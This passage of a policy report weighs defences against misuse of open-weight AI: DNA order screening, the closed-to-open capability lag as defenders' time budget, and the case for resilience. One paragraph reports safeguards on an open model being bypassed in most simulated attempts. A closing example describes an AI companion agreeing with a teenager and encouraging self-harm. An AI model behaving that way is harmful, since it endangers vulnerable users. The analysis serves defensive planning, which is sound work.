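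Screening can fail because the company's process model is incomplete. Its list contains only sequences that people already recognise as dangerous, and the company sees only its own orders. A customer might also find a supplier that does not screen. Governments can make screening compulsory, but a gap in one country weakens the protection everywhere.

Companies also get little feedback about their mistakes, because an order they wrongly approve looks like any other. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to search for gaps in biological safeguards, which would supply some of that feedback. They criticise restrictions on AI models for relying on a single chokepoint. Screening orders would have the same weakness if it were the only defence, so their proposal to track dangerous materials as well is important.

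### How much time defenders have

A new capability usually appears first in closed models, whose developers can limit who uses it. Defenders can prepare during the months before an open-weight model catches up. Their time budget is

spare time = lag between closed and open models − time needed to deploy the defence.

For each open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index to the day the open model's weights became public. AISI made a similar comparison for hacking in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's general index, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) give further estimates.

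| What the researchers measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking ability on a combined index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Raschka |
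| General ability of Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days | Raschka |

Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured to 3 December instead of to the release of its weights on 4 November. The lag to the release, 64 days, is the relevant figure for a time budget because defenders' head start ended when people could download the model.

AISI estimates that the lag in hacking had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer lag on simulated networks is weaker evidence than the result on short tasks, because AISI had fewer network tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so a DNA company cannot use them to estimate how much time it has.

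The next table applies three of the lags to defences with different deployment times, which are invented. The first column uses a general lag because an open model might one day catch up that quickly in hacking.

| Time to deploy the defence | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (browser update) | 1.5 months to spare | 3.5 months to spare | 6.5 months to spare |
| 3 months (company-wide security review) | 1 month late | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
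| 9 months (replacing a hospital's old equipment) | 7 months late | 5 months late | 2 months late |

Even the longest lag is too short for the hospital, which would have to start before the capability appeared or find a quicker temporary measure, such as disconnecting the old equipment from the internet.

The time defenders have also depends on when they can start. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Any extra months help a hospital only if the company warns it or shares the model with people who protect hospitals. Anthropic's early-access programme gave some defenders access about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone.

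Attackers may not have to wait for an open model, however. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people can trick closed models into ignoring their safeguards and that thieves may steal the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's evaluators also met little resistance from the open models they tested. If the safeguards on closed models were equally weak, defenders would have almost no head start on attackers.

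### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks and want it to become central. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work.

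The argument is strongest when restrictions on models would delay a capability by only a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan reason that society would then need to use those months to prepare. A country that relied on restrictions alone would be vulnerable as soon as someone found a cheaper way to train a model. Better defences would still be useful, and they would also protect against attackers who used no AI.

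Resilience also suits a world without a central controller. A hospital that secures its computers is safer even if the hospital in the next town does nothing. Failures are also more likely to stay local, although hospitals that share a supplier can still fail together.

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the neglect of resilience partly to how many people have to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and someone must warn thousands of schools and hospitals and help them respond. They admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. This weakens their case, because a government too disorganised to build resilience cannot rely on it instead of restricting models.

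Governments would also need to know where they are vulnerable. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. Developers could use such assessments too, since resilience is one of the four dimensions in Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework for release decisions.

### Harms that defences cannot absorb

A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but no remedy can bring back someone who has died or make strangers forget an intimate image. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly. Adaptation has to prevent such harms at the avoidance or defence stage, and where neither is reliable, the case for restricting the model before release is much stronger.

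Adaptation can also shift the cost of a release from the developer to those it endangers. A hospital then pays for new equipment because of a decision it had no part in, and the poorest hospitals stay exposed longest. Kapoor and Narayanan count the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience. Public funding would spread the cost more fairly, and a levy on developers would give them a reason to consider that cost before a release.

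Defenders may also be too slow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic of releasing dangerous capabilities calls this overstated, because hospitals cannot change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may have a point, since a good defence is easy to copy but each hospital still has to install it.

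Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He had based that claim on the lack of visible damage in the month after GLM-5.3's release. "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software, then strained emergency security teams. Lambert still sees faster-growing trouble rather than collapse, and notes that an attacker with a working exploit must take several more steps to do harm. But he is nervous about the prediction and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. A few months without a disaster could mean defences are working or attackers are only getting started.

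### What adaptation could do for the teenager

Patching and DNA screening are irrelevant to the companion app, but avoidance, defence and remedy still apply. The initial harm, which nobody intends, is that the companion encourages the teenager to self-harm.

Avoidance would mean fewer teenagers confiding in an unsafe AI companion. Parents could block such apps, and schools could offer someone else to talk to. These steps would be unlikely to end the practice, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. As a defence, schools could teach pupils that a companion may agree with whatever they write, which might make its approval less persuasive. The remedy is for a parent, friend or doctor to notice the danger and get the teenager urgent help.

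These people can act without knowing which model the app uses, and even if its maker ignores a ban on unsafe products. But their feedback is limited because they can observe the teenager but not the conversations, and the teenager may have confided only in the companion. A parent might notice withdrawal or lost sleep and ask about it, or might notice nothing until it was too late to help.

The time budget would not have given them a head start either. A model does not need advanced abilities to agree with a distressed user, and small open-weight models could do so long before the hobbyist trained this one. A school counsellor who reached the teenager in time might save a life, but the app would keep answering its other users in the same way.
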